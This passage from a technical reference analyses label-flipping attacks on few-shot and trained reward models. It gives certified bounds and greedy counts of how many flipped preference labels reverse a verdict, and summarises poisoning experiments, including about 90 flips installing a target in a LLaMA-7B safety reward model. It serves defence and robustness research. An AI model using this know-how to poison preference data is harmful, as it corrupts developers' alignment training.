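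A paid liar would more plausibly want to promote a certain kind of answer, such as long answers or ones that recommend a particular product. To count the flips this takes, a developer has to choose a set of test pairs in advance, each with only one answer of the promoted kind, and state how many pairs that kind must win. With 50 test pairs, for instance, it might have to go from winning 10 to winning 45.

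The number of wins is a safer measure than the average gap in scores, because a few pairs with very large gaps can decide the average. For a centroid model, the average gap is the dot product of w with the average difference vector of the test pairs, so it is no harder to calculate than a single verdict. With either measure, the test detects only the kinds of promotion that somebody thought to look for.

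The last change is a fall in held-out accuracy to chance, which is 50% on preference pairs not used in fitting. He suggests this standard for classifiers, where a procedure has broken down if its rule is no better than a random guess. Lecué and Lerasle generalise the idea with a "breakdown number", which is the number of bad data points needed to push an estimator's error past a level chosen beforehand. A developer who needs 55% accuracy could set the threshold there. Because accuracy doesn't depend on how a model stores its preferences, this is the best of the four changes for comparing different designs or deciding whether a model is worth using.

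Few-shot reward models may start close to chance accuracy. The probe that picked the preferred answer in 57.7% of HH-RLHF pairs would get 577 of 1,000 held-out pairs right, and a net loss of 77 correct answers would bring it down to chance. With 100 held-out pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so it would be hard to tell whether the model had fallen to chance.

Accuracy is also too coarse to detect a targeted attack. If 1% of the held-out pairs involve a particular product, a model that gets all of those wrong loses at most one percentage point of accuracy. Accuracy can fall below chance if the model's preferences are reversed.

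### Why a count needs a percentage beside it

The number of flipped labels and the percentage flipped can rank two models in opposite orders. Reversing one model's verdict might take ten flips out of 1,000 labels, while reversing another's takes three out of 12. The first takes more flips but a much smaller share of the labels, 1% against 25%.

The count and the share also behave differently as a dataset grows. For the textbook mean, one bad value is enough at any size, so the count stays at one while the share falls towards zero. A flipped label can do only limited damage, so if a developer collects ten times as many pairs of the same kind, reversing a given verdict in a centroid model takes about ten times as many flips, and the share hardly changes. Percentages from a large experiment can therefore be a rough guide to a smaller dataset of similar pairs, but raw counts can't.

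The percentage should also be reported with whether the bad labels were flipped or added, because flipping ten labels in a set of 100 pairs corrupts 10% of it, while adding ten bad pairs corrupts 9.1% of the enlarged set. Some percentages are impossible in very small datasets. With 12 labels, a single flip corrupts 8.3% of the data, so an experiment that found damage at 3% corruption can't be matched exactly.

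## Counting the flips that reverse a centroid model's verdict

In the four-pair model, flipping the egg label was enough to reverse the freezer verdict. With only four labels, you can find the fewest flips that reverse a verdict by trying every combination. With 100 labels, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten, and Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) estimate in *Finding Most Influential Sets* that checking them all would take roughly 200 days at a millionth of a second each. For a centroid model, sorting one short list gives the exact answer.

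### More than half the total

Take any test comparison, and let t be the embedding of the answer the model scores higher minus the embedding of the other. Pair i's contribution to the verdict is

aᵢ = dᵢ · t.

(The freezer example also divided each contribution by n. The formulas from here on omit that factor because it is the same for every pair and never changes a verdict.) The model prefers the first answer because the total, T = Σ aᵢ, is positive.

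A flip turns aᵢ into −aᵢ, which lowers the total by 2aᵢ. If someone flips a set S of labels, the new total is

T − 2 Σ aᵢ, summed over the labels in S.

This is negative exactly when the flipped contributions add up to more than half the total, T/2. The flip count is therefore the smallest k for which the k largest contributions add up to more than T/2.

For the freezer question, the contributions are 0.34, 0.06, 0.26 and −0.02, which total 0.64. The egg pair's 0.34 is more than half the total, so flipping that one label reverses the verdict. The next two largest, 0.26 and 0.06, add up to exactly half the total, so an annotator who could flip any label except the egg label could produce a tie at best.

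The rule is greedy because it always takes the largest remaining contribution, and no other choice reverses the verdict with fewer flips. No set of k labels has a larger sum than the k largest contributions. If those add up to more than T/2, flipping them reverses the verdict. If they don't, no other set of k labels does either, and the same argument applies to every smaller set.

A flip count always exists, because the positive contributions alone add up to at least T. It is never more than a bare majority of the labels, because the k largest contributions have an average at least as large as the overall average, so flipping those k labels is enough whenever k is above n/2. The count equals a bare majority when all the contributions are equal.

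Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, arrive at the same rule for image classifiers. They regularise a support vector machine so heavily that every training example gets the same weight whatever its label, as in a centroid model. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they proved that some correct predictions would survive any 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. An earlier method that treats its classifiers as black boxes could not prove this for any prediction beyond 500 flips.

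### Where the greedy rule fails

The proof depends on contributions being additive, which is unusual. In ordinary regression, removing one data point changes the influence of the others. Konrad and Kuschnig write the effect of removing a set as a ratio, where the removed points add to the numerator and subtract from the denominator. In their five-point example, the most influential single point isn't in the most influential set of three. A greedy search misses that set because it picks the single point first and can never drop it.

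Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that greedy selection can fail in linear regression even when it uses the exact effect of removing each point on its own. One cause is near-duplicates. If a dataset has c identical copies of a point, each with leverage h (a measure of how strongly a point pulls the fitted line towards itself), removing all the copies has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. For three copies with a leverage of 0.3, the ratio is 21.

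Flipping labels in a centroid model leaves the other difference vectors and the number of pairs unchanged, so flipping three identical pairs has exactly three times the effect of flipping one.

The attacker's goal also has to be simple. Reversing a verdict means pushing one number below zero, but an attacker who wants to produce particular weights needs flips that add up correctly in every dimension at once. For their simplified form of direct preference optimisation, Yang and colleagues note that even deciding whether such a set of flips exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

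### A bound from lengths alone

Sometimes a developer wants a guarantee that covers every possible test comparison, before anyone has chosen one. Suppose no difference vector is longer than B. One flip moves w by 2dᵢ/n, so k flips move it by at most

2kB/n.

The k flips reach this limit only if all their difference vectors have length B and point the same way. A score gap of g between two answers can change by at most 2kB|t|/n, so reversing the verdict takes more than ng/(2B|t|) flips.

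In the four-pair model, the longest difference vector has length 0.73, t has length 0.49 and the gap is 0.16. These give a lower bound of 0.9 flips. Flips come in whole numbers, so reversing the verdict takes at least one, which matches the exact count.

The bound is much weaker in a realistic embedding, because most difference vectors are nearly at right angles to t. If 1,000 difference vectors of length 1 are scattered evenly through 4,096 dimensions, their contributions to a verdict with |t| = 1 have a standard deviation of only 1/64. If their mean is a fifth of that, the length bound guarantees only that reversing the verdict takes at least two flips, while the exact count is typically around 43. A developer who has the embeddings can compute the exact count, so has little reason to rely on the bound.

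### Twenty, a hundred and a thousand labels

Where does the 43 come from? Suppose the contributions to some verdict follow a normal distribution with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1. On average the labels favour the winning answer, but only slightly, and 42% of them count against it. (This running example, like the other counts below that have no named source, is this reference's own calculation.)

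With 1,000 labels the total is about 200, so the attacker needs to flip labels whose contributions add up to more than 100. The largest few contributions are about 3 each, the 43rd largest is about 1.9, and the top 43 add up to almost exactly 100.

In general, let p be the share of labels flipped, z the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p, and φ(z) the height of the bell curve at z. Averaged over all the labels in the dataset, the top share p contributes φ(z) + 0.2p, and half the total is 0.1. Setting these equal gives p = 4.3%, with z = 1.717, φ(z) = 0.0914 and 0.2p = 0.0086. That is 0.9 of a label in a dataset of 20 and 4.3 labels in a dataset of 100, which round up to 1 and 5 flips.

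| Labels | Flips needed if well chosen | Random flips for a 5% chance of reversal | Random flips for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 5 | about 18 | 50 |
| 1,000 | about 43 | about 374 | 500 |

These figures are for typical datasets. In about two thirds of datasets with 1,000 such labels, the flip count would lie between 35 and 51. With 100 labels, it would lie between 2 and 7 in the same share of datasets. With 20 labels, nearly one dataset in five would favour the other answer by chance, before anyone flipped a label.

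The last two columns describe careless errors that are equally likely on every label. Flipping a random share ρ of the labels multiplies the expected total by 1 − 2ρ, so it reaches zero only when half of them are flipped. Flipping 43 random labels out of 1,000 lowers the expected total from 200 to about 183, which is far from reversing the verdict.

van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, prove the 1 − 2ρ rule for centroid classifiers in general. They also tried it on a toy problem with 800 training examples. With 40% of the labels flipped at random, the centroid method still made no errors, while a lightly regularised support vector machine got 42% of its answers wrong. At 49% the centroid method failed too, with an average error of 34%. This robustness depends on errors that strike every kind of pair at the same rate. If careless annotators mostly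 get the same sort of pair wrong, the rule no longer applies, and in the worst case their errors fall on the very labels an attacker would have chosen.

Small datasets lose much of this protection even when the errors are random. In the 20-label set, flipping one particular label reverses the verdict, and a single random mistake has a one in 20 chance of hitting it. With 1,000 labels, it takes hundreds of random mistakes to create the same risk. Random errors are therefore a greater risk to a few-shot reward model than the figure of one half suggests, though still a smaller one than deliberate corruption.

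### Signal strength sets the share

Signal strength is the mean of the contributions divided by their standard deviation, 0.2 in the running example. If it rises to 1, so that 84% of labels support the verdict, the attacker has to flip 21% of all labels, or about 211 in 1,000. In general, with signal strength s, the equation is φ(z) + sp = s/2. It doesn't include the number of labels, so the share to flip depends only on signal strength, and the number of flips is that share times the size of the dataset.

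| Signal strength | Share to flip, normal contributions | Lowest possible share, any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 21.1% | 14.6% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 27.6% |

The right-hand column drops the assumption of a normal distribution. It uses a result from Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, who study how much an economic finding can change when someone drops a small share of the data. They show that, per data point in the dataset, the top share p can exceed the mean by no more than √(p(1 − p)) standard deviations, whatever the distribution. For a verdict to reverse, √(p(1 − p)) + sp must be more than s/2, and solving for p gives

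p > ½(1 − 1/√(1 + s²)).

The worst case is a dataset where a few labels make equally large contributions and all the rest make equally small ones. Suppose ten labels out of 1,000 contribute 10.15 each and the other 990 contribute 0.0995 each. The mean is still 0.2 and the standard deviation is still 1, but flipping those ten labels is enough to reverse the verdict. Signal strength alone won't reveal this problem, so it's worth sorting the actual contributions instead of relying on the normal column.

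Broderick and colleagues reach the same conclusion about dataset size for a wide class of statistical methods. The change an adversary can cause by removing a fixed share of the data does not shrink as the dataset grows, although the standard error does. In the running example with 1,000 labels, the mean contribution is more than six standard errors above zero, so the verdict would pass any ordinary significance test, but 43 flips would still reverse it.

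Their results are about dropping data, and dropping an example moves the total half as far as flipping its label. In the running example, reversing the verdict takes about 103 deletions instead of 43 flips. The number more than doubles because each deletion removes a smaller contribution than the last.

Dropping very little data can reverse an estimate when the signal is weak. Broderick and colleagues found that leaving out one of about 16,500 households in a study of microcredit in Mexico changed the sign of the estimated effect on business profits. The original estimate was smaller than its standard error.

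Human preference data can be just as fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines leaderboards that rank language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to people's votes. On Chatbot Arena, where anyone can submit a prompt and vote, removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. In both votes, one of the two leading models had lost to a model ranked below 40th. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert annotators, changing the top model took 92 removals out of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that better questions and annotators gave MT-bench a clearer signal, though the number of removals needed also depends on how close the top two models are.

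Kirin's linear probe gives a rough idea of the signal strength a developer should expect from a reward model. It picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of held-out HH-RLHF pairs, which implies a mean score gap of 0.29 standard deviations if the gaps are normally distributed. For a test comparison that lies exactly along the probe's direction, the labelled pairs' contributions would have about that signal strength, and an attacker would need to flip 6.5% of the labels to reverse the verdict. Most verdicts would probably need fewer flips, because a probe is trained to find the direction along which the labels agree best, and a typical comparison lies mostly along other directions, where they agree less.

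Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't protect the model if 7% of an annotation firm's staff are dishonest and know which labels to flip. To raise the share of labels that must be flipped to reverse the verdict, the developer needs clearer comparisons, better annotators or an embedding in which the preference stands out more.

### A count computed on corrupted labels

We have assumed so far that the labels were correct before the attack, but some may already be false. The count is still useful because turning one set of labels into another takes the same number of flips in either direction.

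Suppose it takes at least K flips of the received labels to reverse the verdict. If at most K − 1 of those labels are corrupted, correcting them takes at most K − 1 flips, so a model built from the uncorrupted labels would have given the same verdict. A flip count of K therefore certifies the verdict against K − 1 flips, a number Mohgaonkar and colleagues call the certified radius.

If it takes at least five flips to reverse the verdict in a set of 100 labels, for instance, correct labels would have produced the same verdict, provided no more than four labels are wrong. This holds even against an attacker who knows every embedding and has unlimited computing power, and for any mixture of lies, slips and misread instructions.

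The proviso is the weak point, because the count can't show whether it is true. Suppose an attacker flips the 100 most influential labels out of 1,000 in the running example, far more than necessary. The total falls from 200 to about −191, which reverses the verdict. A developer who then calculates the flip count for the new, false verdict will get about 39, close to the 43 for the correct one. The certificate is still correct, since it guarantees the verdict only if at most 38 labels are wrong, and here 100 are. An attacker who flips only as many labels as necessary is easier to notice, because the total ends up just below zero and the count for the new verdict is 1.

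So the developer needs an outside estimate of how many labels could be false, perhaps from the number each annotator supplied or from a sample that trusted staff relabelled. If reversing a verdict would take well over that number of flips, the developer can conclude that false labels didn't decide it. If it would take fewer, tampering could have decided the verdict, though the count isn't evidence that anyone tampered with the labels.

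The certificate also doesn't show whether honest annotators were right. If they all prefer confident nonsense to a careful answer, the flip count for that verdict will be very high. It assumes the answers and embeddings are fixed, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can write new pairs.

### Turning the whole direction

The same sort works for any change that comes down to one weighted sum reaching zero. For a turn of more than 90°, that sum is the dot product of the old and new weights. Flipping a set S changes that product from |w|² to

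|w|² − (2/n) Σ dᵢ · w, summed over S.

This is the earlier formula with w in place of t. Each pair contributes dᵢ · w, and the flip count is again the smallest k for which the k largest contributions exceed half the total. In the four-pair model the contributions are 0.24, 0.03, 0.20 and −0.02, which total 0.45. The egg pair's 0.24 is more than half of that, so flipping it alone is enough. This agrees with the 108° turn found earlier.

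In a small dataset with long embeddings, though, this count can be misleadingly high. Each difference vector is part of the average, so it aligns with the average to some extent. For example, a dataset might have 100 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, with a real preference of strength 0.2 along one direction and random scatter of standard deviation 1 in every dimension. The contributions to w then have a signal strength of about 6.4, nearly all of it from this built-in alignment, and turning the weights past 90° takes about 44 flips. But even before any flips, the weights pick the preferred answer in only 50.2% of new pairs. The model is hard to turn because it has mostly memorised noise, so an attacker would gain nothing by turning it.

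With 1,000 pairs in the same setting, the count is about 323, still far above the 43 for a single verdict along the true direction. Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, which should shrink the effect, but a developer with fewer pairs than dimensions should still prefer held-out comparisons. The count is still exact for the average score gap over a set of test pairs if the average of their difference vectors replaces t.

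It is harder to find how few flips would change the number of wins, because the labels that reverse one verdict may not reverse another. Sorting the flip counts of the individual verdicts still gives a lower bound. An attacker who wants a certain kind of answer to go from winning 10 of 50 test pairs to winning 45 has to reverse at least 35 of the 40 verdicts that go against those answers. This takes at least as many flips as the largest flip count among the reversed verdicts. The developer can therefore compute the flip count for each of the 40 pairs and sort them, and no attack with fewer flips than the 35th smallest count can succeed. Similarly, lowering held-out accuracy by a net 77 correct answers takes at least as many flips as the 77th smallest count among the pairs the model gets right. These bounds may be well below the true number, because they allow for the possibility that the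 same flips work equally well on every verdict.

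## Bounding the flip count for trained and few-shot models

In a centroid model every label has the same weight, so sorting the contributions gives the exact flip count. Sorting is no longer exact for a trained linear reward head, which weights each pair by qᵢ, the probability it assigns to the answer the annotator rejected. Because qᵢ depends on the fitted weights, which depend on every label, flipping one label also changes how much every other pair counts.

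For most trained heads, the flip count can only be bounded from above and below. A proof that no set of k flips can work gives a lower bound. A set of flips gives an upper bound if retraining the model on the flipped labels confirms that it works.

### The push from a single flip

The egg example showed that flipping a label changes a training step by one difference vector, whatever the current weights are. In general, pair i adds −qᵢdᵢ to the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) with its label as received and (1 − qᵢ)dᵢ with the label flipped, a difference of exactly dᵢ. Training stops where the gradient is zero.

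Yang and colleagues use this identity to analyse attacks. They work with log-linear policies, simplified language models in which an answer's probability is proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of its features. Under direct preference optimisation, each flip shifts such a model's gradient by τdᵢ, where τ is again the strength of the penalty for drifting. For linear rewards, which their appendix covers, the shift is dᵢ.

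Since qᵢ cancels out, a pair that hardly affects the fitted weights can still do a lot of damage if its label is flipped. If the head assigns 99% probability to a pair's label, qᵢ is 0.01 and deleting the pair would change almost nothing. Flipping the label, however, changes the gradient as much as flipping a pair of the same length that is hard for the head to classify.

By contrast, a new pair added by an attacker, with difference vector z, pushes the weights w by z/(1 + e^(w·z)), which shrinks as the model fits the pair's label. Measured along the attacker's target weights, the push is x/(1 + eˣ), where x is the score gap those weights give the new pair. This never exceeds 0.28, however far apart the two answers are.

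*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit to calculate how many added pairs are enough to install a chosen behaviour. This number, mentioned earlier, grows in proportion to the existing dataset, but it is an upper bound, so an attacker may need fewer. The paper's lower bound, for direct preference optimisation, shrinks as the existing dataset grows and eventually becomes too small to rule out any attack.

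### How far k flips can reach

If an attacker wants training to end at particular weights, the flips must cancel the nonzero gradient that the received labels produce there. The flipped pairs' difference vectors must therefore add up to one particular vector, whose length we call P.

As in the centroid model, the sum of k difference vectors, each no longer than B, can't be longer than kB, so the attack needs at least P/B flips. Yang and colleagues assume that no embedding is longer than 1, which limits each difference vector to length 2 and each push to 2τ. Their lower bound is (P − ε)/(2τ) flips, where ε is the distance by which the attacker is willing to miss the target.

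Two further certificates also use the directions of the vectors. Write D for the matrix whose columns are the difference vectors, and ‖D‖ for its spectral norm, the most that D can stretch any vector. Then k flips can produce a sum no longer than

√k ‖D‖.

The other certificate uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two difference vectors. It limits the sum to

B √(k + μk(k − 1)).

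At μ = 1 this is kB again. At μ = 0, where all the vectors are at right angles, it falls to B√k. If P − ε is larger than either limit, no attack with k flips can succeed, whatever search method the attacker uses.

The three bounds can differ a lot. If an attacker wants to reverse the whole weight vector, P is the length of the sum of all the difference vectors. With 1,000 difference vectors of length 1 scattered evenly through 4,096 dimensions, P is about 32. The lower bound on the number of flips is then 32 using lengths alone, about 110 using coherence and about 450 using the spectral norm. An exact reversal requires flipping every label when there are fewer pairs than dimensions, so the true number is 1,000.

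Real embeddings give a looser bound. In a random sample of 401 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset of preferences between Reddit comments, Yang and colleagues measured a coherence of 0.807. At that value ten flips can reach 9.1B, slightly less than the 10B limit from lengths alone. When they instead chose 401 pairs whose difference vectors overlapped less, coherence fell to 0.263 and the reach of ten flips fell to 5.8B.

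A developer could select pairs in this way before anyone labels them, since reversing a vector's sign doesn't change its length, its coherence with the others, or the spectral norm. The drawback is that Yang and colleagues' search method more reliably found the flips it searched for on the less coherent sample.

All three certificates only bound the flip count because computing it exactly is NP-hard. Even with a single feature, it is the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

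### Seven planted flips

Yang and colleagues tested their search methods on the Reddit data. They embedded 20,000 pairs as vectors of 768 numbers using DistilBERT, a small language model that they kept frozen. They then drew 50 pairs, chose seven of them, and computed the gradient shift that flipping those seven labels would cause. Given only that shift, two search methods each identified exactly the seven chosen pairs. The faster one took about a seventh of a millisecond.

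Retraining on the flipped labels changed the policy by 0.224, measured as the total absolute difference in answer probabilities. The policies trained on recovered flips and on planted flips differed by about 0.012. This small difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because it stayed nearly as small at settings where the search missed most of the planted flips. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of pairs, with which different sets of flips can produce similar models.

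The experiment shows that an attacker who knows the embeddings can find a suitable set of flips almost instantly, if one exists. It doesn't show how few flips would cause a particular harm, because the target was whatever the seven random flips produced. Those seven flips were also 14% of the 50 labels, and a developer might well notice an error rate that high by relabelling a sample.

### A certificate for one verdict

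An attacker who only wants to reverse a verdict can use any weights that change the sign of the score gap. A certificate for a verdict therefore has to cover all the weights the attacker could produce.

The missing ingredient is how far the weights move in response to a push. Steeply curved losses resist more. With the averaged logistic loss and penalty λ, the curvature is at least λ in every direction and at most λ + h, where h = ‖D‖²/4n. Yang and colleagues use the lower limit to show that a small leftover gradient leaves the trained weights close to the target. Using both limits gives a sharper result for a verdict. With t again standing for the difference between the test answers' embeddings, k flips can lower the score gap by at most

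(1/n)(M Aₖ + R |t| Lₖ).

Here Aₖ is the sum of the k largest contributions dᵢ · t, and Lₖ is the greatest length of any sum of k difference vectors. M is the average of 1/λ and 1/(λ + h), and R is half the difference between them. The part with M repeats the centroid calculation, and the part with R allows for changes in the other pairs' weights during retraining.

Suppose a developer trains a head with λ = 10 on 100 pairs, using 4,096-dimensional embeddings. Every difference vector has length 8, as does t, and the directions are widely scattered, so ‖D‖ is about 9.25. The contributions add up to 20, and the five largest are 2.7, 2.3, 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9. Reversing a centroid model's verdict would take five flips, because the flipped contributions must exceed half the total, which is 10. The top four add up to 9.1 and the top five to 11.0.

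The trained head scores the winning answer 0.0098 higher. (The gap is tiny because of the strong penalty.) From the figures above, h = 0.214, M = 0.0990 and R = 0.00105. The spectral norm limits L₃ to 9.25 × √3, or 16.0. Three flips can therefore lower the gap by at most

(0.0990 × 7.1 + 0.00105 × 8 × 16.0) / 100 = 0.0084.

That is less than 0.0098, so no three flips can reverse the verdict. The limit for four flips is 0.0106, which is too large to rule them out. The flip count is therefore at least four, and flipping the five largest contributors would very likely reverse the verdict. Using lengths alone, the developer couldn't have ruled out even a single flip.

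The certificate weakens as the penalty decreases. With λ = 1 and the same labels, it guarantees only that reversing the verdict takes at least two flips. R has grown to 0.088, about a tenth of M, and it multiplies a much larger number. Two flips may not be enough, because the proof allows for more adjustment by the other pairs than probably takes place.

### Losses that allow an exact count

A developer who wants an exact answer can change the loss. Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that greedy counting also works for regression with a squared loss. For a reward head, this means training each preferred answer to score one point above its rejected partner. The weights are then

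w = (Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Σ yᵢdᵢ,

where I is the identity matrix and yᵢ is 1 for a label as received and −1 for a flipped one. The matrix in brackets doesn't change when a difference vector changes sign, so each label still adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Pair i's contribution is dᵢ · (Σ dⱼdⱼᵀ + λI)⁻¹t, and the developer can sort these as before. The inverse matrix corrects for overlap between pairs, so ten near-copies of the same comparison count for less than they would in a centroid model.

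Mohgaonkar and colleagues developed the method for very wide neural networks, where it is exact only in the limit of infinite width. A linear head on frozen embeddings needs no such approximation. However, squared loss also penalises a head for preferring the right answer by more than one point, though Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that regression losses often work well for classification in practice.

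LabelCert, an earlier exact method, covers support vector machines with ordinary regularisation. It solves an NP-hard problem, so it can handle only a few hundred training examples. That is a serious limitation for image datasets, but a few-shot reward model has no more examples than that.

### What it costs to install a whole reward model

Kusaka and colleagues start from an attack that already works and ask how few flips would produce the same reward model. Training on either of two sets of flips gives an identical head if their difference vectors have the same sum. Suppose three pairs have the difference vectors (0.3, 0.1), (0.3, −0.1) and (0.6, 0). The first two vectors sum to the third, so an attacker who planned to flip the first two pairs can get the same model by flipping only the third.

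Finding the fewest flips that produce a given reward model is hard if every label must be either flipped or not. Kusaka and colleagues therefore let the attacker change each label's probability by any fraction. This makes the task a convex programme, which standard software solves reliably because any solution that can't be improved locally is the best overall. Whole flips are a special case of fractional ones, so the programme's minimum is a lower bound on the number of whole flips needed to produce the same reward model.

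The attacker then rounds the fractions back to whole labels, which changes the result slightly. In synthetic tests with one label per pair, the rounding error could be as small as about a tenth of the attack's effect if the dataset was large enough.

Kusaka and colleagues began with an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a language model write longer answers, then looked for a version that flips fewer. Each feature, meaning each number in the embedding, adds one equation that the new version has to satisfy, and each preference pair adds one label that it could flip. More pairs per feature should therefore eliminate more flips, and the results on real data fit this well.

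| Dataset | Model | Pairs per feature | Flips saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 2 13B | 14 | 8.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 2 7B | 18 | 10.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 2 13B | 31 | 20.0% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 2 7B | 39 | 29.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% |

On HH-RLHF, the attack that flipped fewer labels also had less effect. With Phi-3.5-mini, it lengthened answers by 27% instead of 55%.

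On a third dataset, Social-Reasoning-RLHF, the method did not reduce the number of flips. Setting aside a fifth of its 3,820 pairs for testing left 3,056, slightly fewer than the 3,072 features of the smallest model. When features outnumber pairs, the difference vectors are almost always linearly independent, so no two sets of flips have the same sum. The original attack is then the only set of flips that produces exactly that reward model. Nearly every few-shot model with a full-length embedding also has more features than pairs, for example 4,096 features and 100 pairs.

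Kusaka and colleagues conclude that models with more features are more robust to label flips. They prove that adding features never reduces the number of flips needed to install a given reward function, as long as the embedding can express that function both with and without the added features. This result is less reassuring for few-shot models, because an attacker who only wants to reverse a verdict has to satisfy one condition instead of 4,096.

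They make a similar point about trainable embeddings. If training can also adjust the embedding, in the worst case all the equations reduce to one, and the attack may need far fewer flipped labels. They consider this too pessimistic for practice, since training would have to produce an embedding that happens to suit the attacker.

The number of features matters when developers compress an embedding to avoid overfitting. In the synthetic tests, savings began at about five pairs per feature. A developer who reduces a 4,096-number embedding to 20 features before fitting 100 labels reaches that ratio, and an attacker can then start to choose between different sets of flips with nearly the same effect.

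### Flipping, retraining and checking

If flipping a set of labels and retraining reverses a verdict, the flip count is at most the size of that set, but it is hard to know which sets to try. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, rank training examples by influence, the estimated change in a prediction from relabelling that example. For a logistic regression head, the estimate takes the exact change in the loss gradient from each flip and divides it by the curvature at the current weights. They add up the estimates, largest first, until the total is large enough that the prediction should change.

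The tests used regularised logistic regression on five datasets, including film reviews, student essays and hate speech. Some of the models used BERT embeddings, which makes them very similar to a linear reward head. The method took less than a third of a second per prediction, and the sets it found often contained less than 2% of the training data.

Many of those sets failed to change the prediction when the researchers retrained the model. With BERT embeddings, retraining changed it for 87% of the sets found on hate speech, 73% on film reviews and only 51% on essays. The paper's abstract says relabelling fewer than 2% of the examples can always flip a prediction, which these results don't support. The estimate captures each flip's effect on the gradient exactly but ignores how the curvature changes as the weights move.

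So a developer should treat the estimated set as a starting point. If retraining doesn't reverse the verdict, the developer can flip the next few labels on the list, preferably after recalculating the ranking, and retrain. Fitting a linear head to a few hundred pairs is quick enough to allow many rounds. In the example with λ = 10, reversing the verdict by retraining with five flips would narrow the flip count to four or five.

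The size of these sets can also reveal a problem that accuracy doesn't show. As Yang, Xu and Yu increased the share of training data they randomly relabelled from 0 to 30%, test accuracy barely fell, but the number of labels that had to be flipped to change a prediction clearly dropped.

### Prototypes and attention heads

Every lower bound so far relies on a fixed embedding and a loss with a single minimum, and Proto-RM has neither. Yang and colleagues show that when the reward model is a full neural network, a flip still shifts the gradient by an exact amount, the difference between the gradients of the two answers' scores. But that difference depends on the network's current parameters, so it changes throughout training, and a certificate calculated at one point may not hold at the next.

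Creating prototypes makes this worse. If the distance threshold in Zhang and colleagues' algorithm is 3, an answer 3.01 from its nearest prototype becomes a new prototype, but one at 2.99 does not. A single flip can move an answer across the threshold by changing which prototypes the algorithm compares it with, or indirectly by shifting the threshold or another answer's embedding. No published bound limits how far a score can then move.

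Choosing attention heads causes a similar jump. If the method in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* kept its choice of heads fixed, flipping one of 12 labels would replace at most a twelfth of the stored average. If the flip also changes which heads are chosen, the method overwrites a different part of the network, and we can no longer infer much from the size of the average. The reward is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1 whichever heads are chosen.

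SparseRM's selection step is easier to bound. One flip among 1,000 pairs changes a feature's score by at most 0.002, so it changes the difference between two features' scores by at most 0.004. If a selected feature leads the highest-scoring excluded feature by 0.04, reversing their order takes at least ten flips. Choosing heads by trial and error provides no such margin to measure. The simplest precaution is to choose the heads using a few labels from trusted staff and then freeze the choice, so that other annotators can affect only the average.

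Without a lower bound, we can only try flipping different sets of labels, and a failed trial doesn't rule out the sets we haven't tried. When a model has very few labels, we can try every small set. With 12 labels, there are only 298 ways to flip one, two or three of them, and if none of those reverses the verdict, the flip count is at least four. With 130 labels, there are 8,385 ways to flip two and 357,760 ways to flip three.

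The head-selection algorithm samples at random, so two runs on identical labels may select different heads and produce different verdicts in close cases. A developer should first run the algorithm several times on the unflipped labels to measure how often the verdict changes without an attack.

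## What poisoning experiments have found

Certificates depend on fixed embeddings, but training most reward models adjusts the whole network, including the embeddings. Researchers have therefore studied these models by experiment, corrupting some labels, retraining the model and seeing what changes. Each successful attack puts an upper limit on the number of flipped labels needed to move the model.

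The best-known experiments date from 2024 and used language models that are now old. Most of their datasets had thousands or hundreds of thousands of pairs.

### Ninety flips in a safety dataset

Wu and colleagues ran the broadest set of tests, covering chatbot safety, simulated robots, Atari video games and shopping recommendations. In each, the attacker flips labels either to make a single target outscore the alternatives or to demote it. To make the attacker's task hard, they chose to promote the option that a reward model trained on uncorrupted labels scored lowest, and to demote the one it scored highest.

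For the safety test, the researchers trained a reward model based on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model, on 30,000 pairs of answers labeled for which was less harmful. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, made both the promotion and demotion attacks completely successful. They ran the other tests five times but this one only once, because of its cost.

Wu and colleagues attribute the low number to the dataset's limited range of prompts and answers. Identical answers appear in many pairs, so an attacker can find plenty of pairs involving answers close to the target.

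The centroid calculation shows how this can make the share so small. Suppose that only 150 of the 30,000 pairs include an answer like the target, that each of them counts equally against it, and that the other pairs contribute nothing. Flipping 76 labels, which is 0.25% of the dataset but just over half of the relevant pairs, then reverses the result. In a dataset of 100 pairs, perhaps only one would include such an answer, and flipping its label (1% of the data) would be enough. The 0.3% figure therefore reflects how many pairs were relevant to the target, so there is no reason to expect it in a dataset with a different mix.

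The attack also worked on the language model trained with the corrupted reward model. The test used a randomly picked target answer, which the language model chose less than 1% of the time without an attack. Flipping 300 labels (1%) made it choose the target 93% of the time, and flipping 1,500 (5%) raised that to 99%.

### The same attack on reviews, robots and games

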